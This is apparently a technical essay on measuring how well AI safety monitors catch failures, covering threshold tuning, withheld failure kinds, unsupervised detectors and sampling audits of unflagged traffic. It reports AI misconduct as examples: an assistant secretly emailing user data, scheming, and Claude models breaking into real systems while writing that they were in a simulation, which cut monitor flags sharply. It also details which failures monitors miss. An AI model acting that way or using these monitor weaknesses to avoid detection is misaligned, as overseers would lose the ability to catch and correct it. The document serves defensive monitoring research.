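Variety hurt in some of Dang and colleagues' tests but helped in Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments. Exposing a CIFAR-10 classifier to 30 classes of outlier gave better detection than exposing it to ten, although going beyond 30 added very little. The results probably differ because Hendrycks and colleagues used outliers to train the score, which can learn something from each kind. A threshold is a single number, so tuning it on a pooled set makes it a compromise between kinds. It therefore seems sensible to train the score on varied stand-ins and tune the threshold on a narrower set, based on the failures the developer expects.

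*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) recommends first analysing what could go wrong in the particular application, then testing the monitor on every threat the analysis finds. For a self-driving car, those threats might include a dog on the road, an overturned truck, and black lines painted to imitate a lane.

When a tuning set contains several kinds of stand-in, their proportions affect the choice of threshold. Suppose 90% of stand-ins are an easy kind that follows N(5,1) and 10% are a hard kind that follows N(2,1). A threshold of 1.97 misses 5% of the pool, but 49% of the hard kind. If half of the real failures turn out to be hard, the miss rate will be 24%. The developer can avoid guessing the proportions by requiring a miss rate of at most 5% on each kind separately, because the limit then holds for any mixture of them. Here,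 that requires lowering the threshold to 0.36, which raises false alarms from 2% to 36%. It also takes more stand-ins. To be 95% confident that ten kinds all meet the limit, the developer needs 104 of each, with no misses.

Known failures and random points can also complement each other in training. Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, give the example of a classifier that learns illness from patients with high blood pressure. It may treat very low pressure as healthy, because such readings are rare among healthy people but even rarer among the known patients. They therefore train on failures with density

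w × (density of known failures) + (1 − w) × (uniform density),

which stays above zero everywhere. They add as many random points as there are real examples, acceptable and unacceptable together. This improved detection for 19 of 24 kinds of anomaly that were absent from training.

Developers can also supplement a few real failures with model-written variants of them. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) found in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* that, on spam and honesty tasks, adding such variants could help about as much as doubling the number of real examples, but adding too many made the probes worse.

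The difficulty of the stand-ins also matters. In *Visual Anomaly Synthesis for Model Selection Under Data Scarcity*, Pröll, Kraxner and colleagues (2026) used an image-editing model to add defects of four severities to photographs of flawless objects. They used the edited photographs to choose a detector for each of 15 kinds of object, then measured how far each chosen detector's AUC on real defects fell short of the best available detector's. The average shortfall was 1.6 percentage points when they chose using the mildest defects, and about 2.5 for each of the three more severe levels. The best single detector for all objects, which they picked using the real defects, fell short by 2.9. Severe defects are less useful for choosing a detector because nearly every detector catches them.

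### Noticing a threshold that fits the stand-ins' quirks

Suppose a language model writes a thousand false announcements that a playlist is ready, and most of them open with "Great news!" A monitor can catch these by their opening, so its miss rate on them will be a poor guide to how often it misses real lies. Hendrycks and colleagues found something similar when they used unprocessed text as outliers. Their classifiers could recognise the outliers by easy cues, and they detected other unfamiliar text better once the researchers had made the outliers look more like the familiar data.

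One check is to have the same generator produce acceptable examples. If the monitor flags its honest announcements more often than honest announcements from real traffic, it is probably reacting to the generator's style. Pröll and colleagues did this with photographs of a water turbine, asking the editing model for versions without defects. Their detectors ranked a harmless edit as more suspicious than an untouched photograph 58% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected by chance. They ranked defects correctly 98% of the time. The researchers had no photographs of real defects in that turbine, so they could not test whether the detectors would find those.

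Repeated tuning on the same stand-ins can also make a monitor look better than it is. In *Constitutional Black Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM*, picking the best of 15 candidate prompts for the monitor worked as well as extensive refinement by people or software, and further optimisation soon led to overfitting. Even picking the best of 15 makes the 59-example test less reliable. If 15 monitors each have a true miss rate of 5% and their results are independent, there is a 53% chance that at least one catches all 59 stand-ins. The developer should test the chosen monitor on new stand-ins, or use 112 from the start to allow for the 15 attempts.

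Repeating the calibration with different random samples also helps. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) repeated it for two systems that set their thresholds on randomly chosen events, and found that detection rates differed by as much as 70 percentage points between samples. A threshold that varies this much is unreliable even for the data at hand, though a stable one can still be wrong for real failures.

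Stand-ins can also come from different sources than real failures. *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2025) compares probes trained on a model's natural behaviour with probes trained on behaviour that researchers had prompted or encouraged with incentives, or on text the model hadn't produced. Probes for behaviour that is plain from the text transferred well between these sources, but probes for deception and *sandbagging* (deliberately performing below one's ability) often did not. The paper recommends testing probes on cases where the monitored model has an incentive to misbehave and does so without being told to, because those results help predict which probes will fail in real use.

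## Testing monitors on kinds of failure withheld from them

A miss rate measured on stand-ins holds only for failures that resemble them. A developer who has collected several kinds of failure can also use them to imitate the situation that matters more, in which the monitor meets a kind that nobody has collected:

1. Pick one kind of failure and remove every example of it from training, and from any data used to choose the monitor's settings.
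2. Build the monitor and set t on acceptable calibration data, for instance so that it flags 1% of them.
3. Run the monitor on the withheld kind. The share that scores above t is the detection rate for that kind.

The result is too optimistic if the withheld kind influences either of the first two steps. Researchers studying image classifiers often made this mistake by tuning a detector on the same collection of unfamiliar images they later tested it on. *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) proposed using three collections: familiar images for training, one unfamiliar collection for tuning and a different one for testing. Detectors that had looked accurate in earlier papers did much worse under this protocol. The protocol still needs some failures to set the threshold, as did the experiment in which Dang and colleagues withheld one threat at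 a time. Setting t using only acceptable data removes that need.

### Seven kinds of failure that were new to the monitor

Companies train their guard models on enormous safety collections, so an outsider can't easily find a failure that is new to them. Feng and colleagues got round this by training their own monitors on a deliberately narrow set of 85,164 conversations, labeled safe or unsafe. They then tested these monitors on seven kinds of failure that they had kept out of the set:

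- *Jailbreaks*, such as a harmful request written in a simple cipher.
- *False reports about functions*, including the "Gym Beats" playlist.
- *Secret function calls*. In one conversation, a user asks whether 17 is prime, and the assistant also emails the user's data to someone else without mentioning it.
- *Insecure code*, which works but contains security holes.
- *Scheming*, where the assistant reasons about how to harm the user without being noticed.
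- *Extreme sycophancy*. One assistant congratulates a user who claims to have murdered 13 people.
- *Controlling replies*, which subtly steer the user towards harmful behaviour.

Their basic monitor is a classifier built on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google. They combined it with two novelty detectors, which score how unusual a conversation is. One uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model trained on the safe conversations predicts each word. The other uses the Mahalanobis distance of the classifier's internal activity from its activity on safe conversations. The combined score is

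classifier score + λ × novelty score,

where λ is the largest weight that doesn't reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations.

Building these monitors therefore required known unsafe conversations, some to train the classifier and others to choose λ. Feng and colleagues set the threshold using only 2,160 safe conversations, so that each monitor flagged 1% of them, or about 22. With so few flagged, the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.5%.

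The table gives detection rates at that threshold. The right-hand column comes from a separate experiment, in which the other six kinds of failure were added to the classifier's training data and the classifier was tested on the seventh.

| Withheld kind | Classifier alone | With both novelty detectors | Classifier trained on the other six kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% | 61.2% |
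| False reports about functions | 0.6% | 0.7% | 30.7% |
| Secret function calls | 2.8% | 2.2% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% | 58.2% |
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 39.2% | 51.8% |

Feng and colleagues report higher average detection rates, 38.8% for the classifier alone and 45.7% with both novelty detectors, because they include an eighth test set of unsafe conversations of the familiar kind. Each monitor caught about 91% of that set. Excluding it lowers both averages but makes the improvement slightly larger.

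Nearly all the improvement came from the four kinds of failure the classifier already partly caught. The combined monitor caught between 0.6% and 2.2% of each of the other three, while flagging conversations at random would catch 1%. The classifier alone caught none of the 1,998 examples of insecure code, so it must have scored them as safer than much of the ordinary safe conversation. Classifiers built on five other language models caught none of them either. The paper's opening diagram shows a novelty detector catching an assistant that lies about a failed function call, but in the test adding the two detectors raised detection of such lies by only 0.1 points.

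This is partly because perplexity is averaged over the whole conversation. Flattery runs through an entire reply and raises the average, whereas a false report may contain only a few surprising words. The Mahalanobis distance has a different limitation. In one of the larger classifiers, activity on familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe, and some of the withheld kinds also fell near that line because training had not required the classifier to represent what made them different.

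The benefit of the Mahalanobis distance also depended on how Feng and colleagues read the model's activity. Of the six ways they tried, five raised their eight-set average from 38.8% to between 39.3% and 40.6%, while the sixth raised it to 44.8%. There is a sensible reason to prefer the sixth, since it reads the trained classifier at the end of the conversation, where training concentrates information about safety. But the comparison they report uses the withheld kinds of failure, so the choice leaks a little information about those kinds into the test.

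Feng and colleagues checked more carefully for leaks in the training data by asking a language model whether sampled conversations had the property that defined each withheld kind. The model flagged under 1% of the classifier's training conversations for four kinds, but 2.9% for jailbreaks and 7.8% for controlling replies. Feng and colleagues attribute most of these matches to the model's mistakes, which is plausible. Still, controlling replies, which had the most matches, were also the kind the classifier caught most often. They are probably the least new of the seven kinds, because the training data already contained harmful advice.

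### Known failures helped more than novelty detectors

Feng and colleagues designed the experiment behind the right-hand column to test whether more varied training data would solve the problem. They compared its results with those of six classifiers, each trained on only one extra kind of failure, counting a withheld failure as caught if at least one of the six caught it. The two sets of results were similar for most kinds, and the researchers concluded that variety helps only sometimes.

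That comparison favours the six classifiers because each can flag a different 1% of acceptable conversations, so together they may flag up to 6%. When both methods were held to a false-alarm rate of 1%, a single classifier trained on all six extra kinds had an average detection rate of 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the original classifier combined with both novelty detectors. The single classifier did better for all six language models in the study.

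Similarity between kinds of failure explains some of this. Adding secret function calls alone to the training data raised detection of false reports from 0.6% to 28.4%. Insecure code isn't very similar to any of the other six kinds, and training on them barely improved its detection. A developer who has examples of several kinds of failure should therefore probably train on all of them before adding novelty detectors, but shouldn't expect this to help with a failure unlike any of them.

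### Comparing monitors at the same false-alarm rate

How much a novelty detector helps depends on how many false alarms the operator can accept. The next table gives Feng and colleagues' averages across eight sets at three limits on false alarms.

| Monitor | 0.5% false alarms | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 33.7% | 38.8% | 44.1% |
| With perplexity | 36.0% | 43.1% | 48.2% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 34.9% | 43.1% | 56.3% |
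| With both | 35.5% | 44.8% | 50.2% |

(Their main results give 44.8% and 45.7% for the bottom two rows at 1%, and they don't explain the difference.) Adding the Mahalanobis distance gains 12 points at a limit of 2% but only one point at 0.5%, so it would barely help an operator with a strict limit.

All of these limits apply to safe conversations like those in training. To test the monitors on safe but unfamiliar input, Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The classifier alone flagged none of them. Combined with perplexity, it flagged 10.9%; with the Mahalanobis distance, 98.4%; and with both, 97.8%.

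Even a little such traffic can cancel the benefit. If 1% of acceptable conversations are in languages new to the monitor, the classifier with the Mahalanobis distance flags 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 98.4%, or about 2%, of acceptable traffic. An operator who can accept that many false alarms could catch about as many failures by lowering the plain classifier's threshold until it also flags 2%.

Feng and colleagues then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data that define ordinary activity. False alarms on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average detection stayed at 44.8%. A few examples can therefore reduce false alarms on unusual but harmless activity that someone has noticed, although 7.6% is still well above the 1% limit. None of the withheld kinds of failure consisted of Swahili conversations, so the test could not show whether the monitor had also started to accept harmful Swahili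 conversations.

### Two monitors built from safe text

Other researchers have tried to do without unsafe examples altogether. Ganguly and colleagues built a monitor, called T3, that works as follows:

1. Three language models each turn a text into a point, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.
2. Each safe reference text gets a ball around its point, just large enough to hold its k nearest neighbours among the reference texts. Each new text gets a ball that holds its k nearest neighbours among the other new texts.
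3. The monitor takes four measurements of each new text. *Precision* is 1 if the text lies inside any reference text's ball, and *density* depends on how many such balls it lies inside. *Coverage* is 1 if its own ball contains any reference text, and *recall* is the share of reference texts it contains.
4. The three language models give 12 measurements in total. A one-class support vector machine or a mixture of bell curves, fitted to safe texts, turns them into a score.

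If n new texts come from the same distribution as m reference texts, recall averages k/n and density averages 1/m. Ganguly and colleagues prove that some of the measurements tend to be lower when the distributions differ. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive social-media posts, the support vector machine version of T3 had an AUC of 0.994. At a threshold that caught 95% of the offensive posts, it flagged 2.0% of safe texts.

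*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* describes a method that reads the monitored model's internal activity at the end of its own reply. The simpler of its two versions, FreqMask-KM, has four steps:

1. A *sparse autoencoder* translates the activity into 16,384 features. This is a network that learns to rebuild the activity of safe texts from a few active features at a time, about 66 on average for the model LLaMA 3.
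2. A clustering algorithm sorts the safe texts into 50 to 200 groups with similar features.
3. The method keeps only the features that are most often active in safe texts, between 25 and 400 of them, and ignores the rest.
4. A new text x goes to the group with the nearest centre, μ. Its score is the sum of |zⱼ(x) − μⱼ| over the kept features, where zⱼ(x) is the strength of feature j.

Distances in thousands of dimensions are usually a poor guide to which texts are unusual, so the method relies on *local sparsity*, meaning that similar texts share most of their active features. In a typical group of similar texts on LLaMA 3, 22 directions accounted for 90% of the variation among the group's most frequently active features. Safe and harmful texts in the same group mostly activated the same features, but with different strengths.

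The harmful test items were requests for harmful content from BeaverTails, hateful language from ToxiGen, and attacks from HarmBench. The table gives averages over these three categories. For comparison, the right-hand column gives results for an ordinary linear classifier trained on labeled harmful examples.

| Monitored model | AUC of FreqMask-KM | Its detection rate at 5% false alarms | Detection rate of the trained classifier |
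|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 68% | 96% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.937 | 46% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 43% | 96% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900 | 54% | 95% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 26% | 94% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 | 29% | 88% |

The more elaborate version, which learns a separate selection of features for each group, caught 36% to 72%. A mixture of bell curves fitted directly to the model's activity did about as well, at 34% to 73%.

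AUC is a poor guide to these detection rates. FreqMask-KM had its highest AUC on LLaMA 3, yet missed more than half of the harmful items there. On Ministral, a one-class support vector machine had a lower AUC than FreqMask-KM (0.829 against 0.914) but caught slightly more harmful items at a 5% false alarm rate. AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones no operator would use because they flag most acceptable traffic.

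### Why one looks nearly perfect and the other doesn't

Ganguly and colleagues used the harmful posts themselves to find the threshold for T3's OffensEval result, so a developer with only acceptable data could not have found that threshold. However, this doesn't explain the gap between T3 and FreqMask-KM. If T3 catches 95% of the harmful posts while flagging 2% of safe texts, it must catch at least 95% when allowed to flag 5% of safe texts. FreqMask-KM caught between 26% and 68% at that limit.

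A likelier explanation is where the texts came from. T3's safe texts were mostly instructions and conversations written for AI assistants, while the offensive texts were social-media posts. A monitor could separate the two well by recognising social-media posts, whether or not they were offensive. The same doubt applies to T3's result on requests that break workplace rules, where it caught 95% of them while flagging only 0.4% of safe texts. Ganguly and colleagues compared those requests with general instructions rather than with harmless workplace requests.

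For FreqMask-KM, the safe texts included the harmless parts of BeaverTails and ToxiGen, along with the monitored model's refusals of HarmBench attacks, so recognising which dataset a text came from was much less useful for telling whether it was harmful. This makes the test harder and more like deployment, where harmful and harmless requests arrive through the same chat window.

T3 also did worse when the texts were more alike. OR-Bench contains harmful requests and safe ones that sound dangerous. T3 had to flag 22% to 25% of the safe requests there to catch 95% of the harmful ones, even though Ganguly and colleagues had refitted it to safe requests from that collection. On BeaverTails, where harmful requests often read like ordinary ones, its AUC was between 0.61 and 0.73. It did no better than chance on pairs of replies from a single collection, where human raters had preferred one reply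 to the other. Ganguly and colleagues note that many of the preferred replies were themselves toxic, so that test may have been impossible for any monitor.

They also have a good counterexample in T3's AUC of 0.98 on jailbreaks that disguise harmful requests as a student's innocent questions. But a single method generated those jailbreaks, so they may share a recognisable style. Testing T3 on harmless questions rewritten by the same method would show whether it detects that style or the harm. Harmless edits provided the same kind of check for Pröll and colleagues' turbine photographs.

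T3 has another advantage in these tests that it might lose in deployment, because coverage and recall depend on the other new texts that arrive with the one being scored. Suppose a harmful text lies in a region where harmful texts are 50 times as dense as safe ones. If half of the new texts are harmful, its neighbours are nearly all harmful and very close, so its ball contains only about 4% as many reference texts as it would in ordinary traffic. If one new text in 10,000 is harmful, the ball contains 99.5% as many, and the signal disappears. In effect, these measurements test whether a region is over-represented in traffic, as Blanchard and colleagues' classifier does, and they also weaken when failures are rare.

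Ganguly and colleagues' experiments suggest that T3's accuracy depends heavily on the measurements that use the other new texts. With all four measurements, T3 flagged about 1% to 2% of safe texts while detecting 95% of unsafe ones. When it used only precision and density, which don't depend on the other new texts, it flagged 20% to 35% of safe texts.

Their comparisons with other monitors also need care. They describe the 2.0% on OffensEval as a 37-fold reduction over the best alternative, which flagged 75.2%. But Perspective, a commercial service for rating comments that is also in their results, flagged only 51.7%. On a second collection of offensive posts, the advantage over Perspective was only threefold. Some other monitors flagged 100% because they gave little more than a yes-or-no verdict. If such a monitor's "unsafe" verdicts cover fewer than 95% of harmful texts, it can reach 95%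 detection only by flagging everything. Comparing all the monitors at the false-alarm rate of those verdicts would have been fairer.

FreqMask-KM was also tuned using harmful examples. Its number of groups and the number of features to keep were chosen by AUC, which can't be calculated without such examples. With 100 groups on Qwen3, keeping 50 features gave an AUC of 0.38, worse than chance, while keeping 200 gave 0.915. A developer with only safe texts could not have known which setting was better.

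### What a small labeled sample adds

A harder test of FreqMask-KM added harmless texts from two collections that the monitor had never seen. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe texts, FreqMask-KM flagged between 12% and 92% of the new harmless ones, depending on the monitored model. It caught between 0% and 30% of the harmful items, even less than in the table above. The most likely reason for the lower catch rate is that the table weights three categories of harm equally, while this test pools all the items, so the largest category dominates the result.

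They then labeled 1% of the harmful items, roughly 3,100, and 1% of the new harmless ones. With these and a large sample of familiar safe texts, they replaced each score s with

a_c·s + b_c,

where a_c and b_c are fitted separately for each group c. Groups with few labeled examples stay close to a fit for all groups together. Detection rose to between 68% and 98%, and false alarms on the new harmless texts fell to 4.1% or less. Even about ten examples of each type improved the AUC for every model.

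The method works because harmful texts and new harmless ones tend to fall into different groups. Half of the harmful items fell into two to nine groups, and half of the new harmless ones fell into one to three other groups. The labels therefore let the monitor identify the groups where harmful text is concentrated. But the labelled examples came from the same three categories of harm as the test items, so the gain is evidence about known kinds of failure, not withheld ones. A stricter experiment would label examples from two of the categories and test on the third.

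### What seven withheld kinds can prove

Suppose a developer has measured a monitor's detection rate on seven withheld kinds of failure and wants to predict its rate on the next kind to appear. The prediction needs an assumption connecting the next kind to the other seven. A natural one is that the eight kinds are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of appearance was equally likely. Each kind is then equally likely to have the lowest detection rate, so the probability that the monitor's rate on the next kind is below its lowest rate on the other seven is at most 1/8.

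This argument is the one behind conformal p-values, applied to whole kinds of failure instead of single items. More generally, if a monitor has been tested on K kinds of failure, the probability that its detection rate on the next kind will be below the k-th lowest of those K rates is at most k/(K + 1).

For Feng and colleagues' monitor with both novelty detectors, the lowest catch rate is 0.6%, for insecure code. The monitor will therefore catch at least 0.6% of the next kind of failure with probability at least 7/8. Flagging at random would catch 1%. The third-lowest rate is 2.2%, which the monitor will exceed with probability at least 5/8. The fourth-lowest is 51.4%, but the guaranteed probability of exceeding it is only 1/2.

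Collecting more conversations of each kind would hardly help. Feng and colleagues had between 583 and 2,203 of each, so they already know each rate to within about four percentage points. The number of kinds limits the conclusion. A developer needs 19 withheld kinds to have at most a 5% chance that the monitor does worse on the next kind than on the worst of those 19. The result is useful only if the monitor does well on all 19.

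A claim about future kinds of failure in general takes even more evidence. If the seven kinds are independent draws from some large population, the developer can be 95% confident only that at least 65% of kinds in that population have a detection rate as high as the lowest rate among the seven. Raising that 65% to 95% takes 59 kinds, by the same calculation as for the 59 single stand-ins.

The bound also assumes that all the rates belong to one fixed monitor. It doesn't strictly apply to the classifiers trained on six extra kinds, because each of their seven detection rates comes from a different classifier. A developer would deploy yet another classifier, trained on all seven kinds.

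Exchangeability is doubtful, partly because it's unclear what counts as one kind. Feng and colleagues' two kinds of deception about functions are closely related, and a researcher who divided jailbreaks by technique could turn seven kinds into twenty without learning much more. Researchers also choose kinds they know how to produce. In the scheming conversations, the assistant's private reasoning is visible and states its hidden goal explicitly. The combined monitor still missed nearly half of these conversations, and an assistant that didn't write down its plan would probably be harder to catch.

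The kinds of failure that appear in deployment may also be harder to catch than those in a test, because retraining removes the easily caught kinds and attackers avoid them. As with stand-ins, developers who use the seven kinds to choose between monitors need new kinds to test the monitor they pick.

Tests on withheld kinds of failure are much better at exposing a monitor's weaknesses than at predicting how well it will catch future failures. Feng and colleagues' classifier missed all 1,998 examples of insecure code. Concluding that it cannot detect insecure code requires no assumption about future failures. A developer planning to use the classifier with a coding assistant would learn this before launch.

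## Auditing what the monitor let through

Once a monitor is running, people can read a random sample of the items it did not flag. Any missed failure they find comes from Q itself. This review provides the first direct evidence about misses. It requires no assumption about what failures look like, as long as reviewers can recognise one when they read it.

### The rule of three

Suppose reviewers check a random sample of n unflagged items and find no failures. If a share r of all unflagged items were failures, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)ⁿ. As with the 59 caught stand-ins, the reviewers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any r that makes this chance less than 5%. Solving (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit on r of about (ln 20)/n, or roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

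The limit rises if the sample does contain failures:

| Failures found in n items | Best estimate of r | 95% upper limit on r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0/n |
| 1 | 1/n | 4.7/n |
| 2 | 2/n | 6.3/n |
| 5 | 5/n | 10.5/n |

The miss rate can be high even when r is low. Suppose a monitor reads a million items and flags 10,000, of which reviewers confirm 100 as failures. The reviewers then read 3,000 of the 990,000 unflagged items and find no failures. So r is at most 0.1%, but 0.1% of 990,000 is about 1,000, so the monitor may have missed 1,000 failures while catching 100, a miss rate of 91%. If the reviewers instead read 300,000 unflagged items and again found no failures, the limit would fall to about ten missed failures and a miss rate of about 9%.

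Showing that the miss rate is at most L takes about 3/(πL) clean reviews, where π is the fraction of traffic that is unacceptable. For a limit of 10%, that is 3,000 reviews if 1% of traffic is unacceptable, but 3 million if one item in 100,000 is. This is still far fewer items than statistical unmixing of unlabelled traffic needs.

If there are too many alarms to read, reviewers can sample those as well. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes this design for document searches and warns that the estimate is biased because it depends on a ratio. It is safer to calculate a separate limit for each sample, at 97.5% confidence. If reviewers read 1,000 of the 10,000 alarms and confirm ten, the monitor has probably caught about 100 failures, but it may have caught only 48. Even if reviewers find no failures in 300,000 unflagged items, sampling the alarms raises the upper limit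 on the miss rate from 9% to about 20%.

### Why reading the alarms is not enough

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) studies filters that choose which items people will read, such as searches for evidence in a lawsuit. It proves that labels on the chosen items cannot give any useful limit on how much the filter missed. Likewise, a monitor's alarms would look the same whether the items it let through contained no failures or thousands.

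The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the AI developer Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, all but 62 from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the deliberate attempts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is good evidence about the flagged transcripts, but it puts no upper bound on how many harmful ones Sonnet 5 failed to flag. Even if staff had also reviewed 3,000 unflagged chats and found none harmful, about 133,000 harmful ones could still have gone unflagged.

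Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also show that choosing items more cleverly cannot reduce the work by much in the worst case. Suppose m failures are placed at random among N unflagged items. Reviewers who read k items find at least one failure with probability at most km/N. If they find none, they see exactly what they would see in a pool with no failures. If the audit must pass a pool with no failures 95% of the time and a pool with m failures at most 5% of the time, k must be at least 0.9N/m. Ruling out ten missed failures among 990,000 items therefore takes at least 89,100 reviews. A plain random sample needs about 256,000.

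The audit also covers only the pool it samples from. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, which no sample of the 141,000 could have revealed.

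The pool should also include items that the monitor never reads. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that before these incidents, the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. The four incidents involved seven test runs, and a 5% random sample would have had only a 30% chance of including any of them. Sampling is therefore much better for putting an upper limit on a rate than for finding a handful of rare events.

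Developers don't always publish the numbers that the rule of three requires. In its risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that staff spent tens of hours reading transcripts and did not see many important misses. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts by random sampling, text searches or other methods that did not depend on a model's scores. This is reassuring, but to calculate an upper limit on the miss rate, readers would need the number of randomly chosen transcripts and the number of misses among them.

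### Reading more items near the threshold

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) considers the same problem for social media, where perhaps one item in 1,000 is a violation that the moderation system missed. Estimating such a rate with a standard error of one tenth of its value takes about 100,000 randomly chosen items. Reviewers can often review fewer items if they concentrate on those more likely to be failures.

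Let cᵢ be the chance that item i enters the sample. The estimated number of missed failures is then

Σ 1/cᵢ, added up over the failures that reviewers find.

A failure selected with a one-in-six chance counts as six. Each missed failure adds 1/cᵢ to the estimate with probability cᵢ, its chance of selection, so it adds 1 on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased, provided cᵢ is above zero for every item that could be a failure. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) states a similar condition for measuring image classifiers on rare categories.

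*On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) uses these weights to count false alarms. When false alarms are rare, a plain random sample often contains none, so the estimate is zero. The paper therefore samples more heavily from pairs of texts that a language model represents as similar, because a classifier is more likely to match those by mistake.

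The obvious place to look for failures a safety monitor missed is just below its threshold. In the bell-curve example, acceptable items have scores from N(0,1), failures have scores from N(3,1), and the threshold t is 2.33. About 9% of acceptable items and 83% of missed failures score between 1.28 and 2.33. Suppose 990,000 unflagged items include 100 failures, 83 in this band and 17 below it. The table compares ways to allocate 30,000 reviews.

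| Reviews in the band | Reviews below it | Average estimate of missed failures | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 (as in a plain random sample) | 27,300 | 100 | 57 |
| 15,000 | 15,000 | 100 | 38 |
| 27,000 | 3,000 | 100 | 73 |
| 30,000 | 0 | 83 | 13 |

An even split is about as precise as 65,000 plain random reviews. Moving more reviews into the band makes the estimate worse, because each failure found below the band then counts as 300, and the estimate depends heavily on whether reviewers happen to find one. The audit in the last row has the smallest standard error, but it would still report about 83 failures if there were a thousand below the band.

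The even split also has a drawback. If reviewers find no failures, they can only conclude that the monitor missed at most about 180, because all the missed failures could be below the band. A plain random sample of the same size would lower that limit to about 100. Weighted sampling improves the estimate if the monitor's scores are roughly right, but weakens the guarantee if they aren't.

A related approach uses the score to decide which items people must read before release. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) does this with an automated safety judge, and aims to let at most a chosen share of unsafe responses escape human review. Its results come from two collections in which 30% and 21% of responses were unsafe, so they may not carry over to traffic where failures are rare.

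### Estimating the total from two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, *capture-recapture*, can estimate how many failures two detectors both missed, without anyone reading unflagged items.

Suppose two detectors run on the same traffic. After reviewers have removed the false alarms, detector A has caught 40 failures and detector B has caught 30, with 20 in common. A caught 20 of B's 30, or two thirds. If A is equally good at catching the failures that B missed, its 40 catches are two thirds of the total, so there are

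40 × 30/20 = 60 failures.

The two detectors caught 50 different failures between them, which leaves an estimated ten that both missed. Chance alone gives the total of 60 a standard error of about five.

The estimate depends on the assumption that the detectors miss failures independently. If both detectors miss another 60 failures because they look ordinary, the counts of 40, 30 and 20 stay the same, but the number missed by both is 70 instead of 10.

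This can happen even when the detectors have different designs. Suppose there are 50 easy failures, which each detector catches 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which each catches 10% of the time. Even if the detectors are independent within each group, each catches about 50 failures, with 41 in common. The formula then gives a total of 61 failures instead of 100, and about two missed by both detectors instead of 41. Detectors that specialise in different failures cause the opposite error, because they have few catches in common and the estimate is too high.

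Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report an overlap of this kind in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, where Claude judges the safety of each conversation right after it replies. On Claude Fable 5, these judgements flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the two methods were independent and the classifier's flags were all correct, 78% would estimate the detection rate of self-assessment. But both methods judge the same conversations, and both could easily miss a disguised request. Self-assessment also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, so their flags were not a complete list of failures.

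OpenAI has reported that its monitor for internal AI agents flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. The overlap formula would then give zero as the number missed by both. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, objects that this result is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

### When reviewers make mistakes

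The limits so far assume that reviewers judge every item correctly. If they recognise a missed failure with probability h, a clean sample of n items only shows that r is at most about 3/(hn). With 300,000 clean reviews and h = 50%, the monitor in the first example may have missed up to 20 failures instead of up to ten, and the limit on its miss rate rises from 9% to 17%. For failures that reviewers never recognise, h is zero and the sample sets no limit.

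Reviewers can also mistake acceptable items for failures. If this happens with probability e, the share of the sample that they call failures is, on average,

o = hr + e(1 − r), so r = (o − e)/(h − e).

This correction is fragile when failures are rare. If e is 0.1% and r is 0.001%, reviewers will report about 300 failures in 300,000 items, of which three or fewer are real. Having a second reviewer check all 300 is better, but it won't catch failures the first reviewer missed, which could be anywhere in the other 299,700 items.

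A second reviewer can catch failures the first one missed only if they don't both make the same mistakes. Two reviewers who each recognise 70% of failures will together recognise 91% if their errors are independent, but only 70% if they miss the same failures.

An AI model's own explanation can mislead everyone who reads it. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read this reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't. But a monitor that can't read the reasoning can miss other failures. In another incident, the monitor would probably have flagged nothing if the model hadn't noticed the harm and written about it. A sensible audit might therefore give some reviewers the reasoning and others only the actions.

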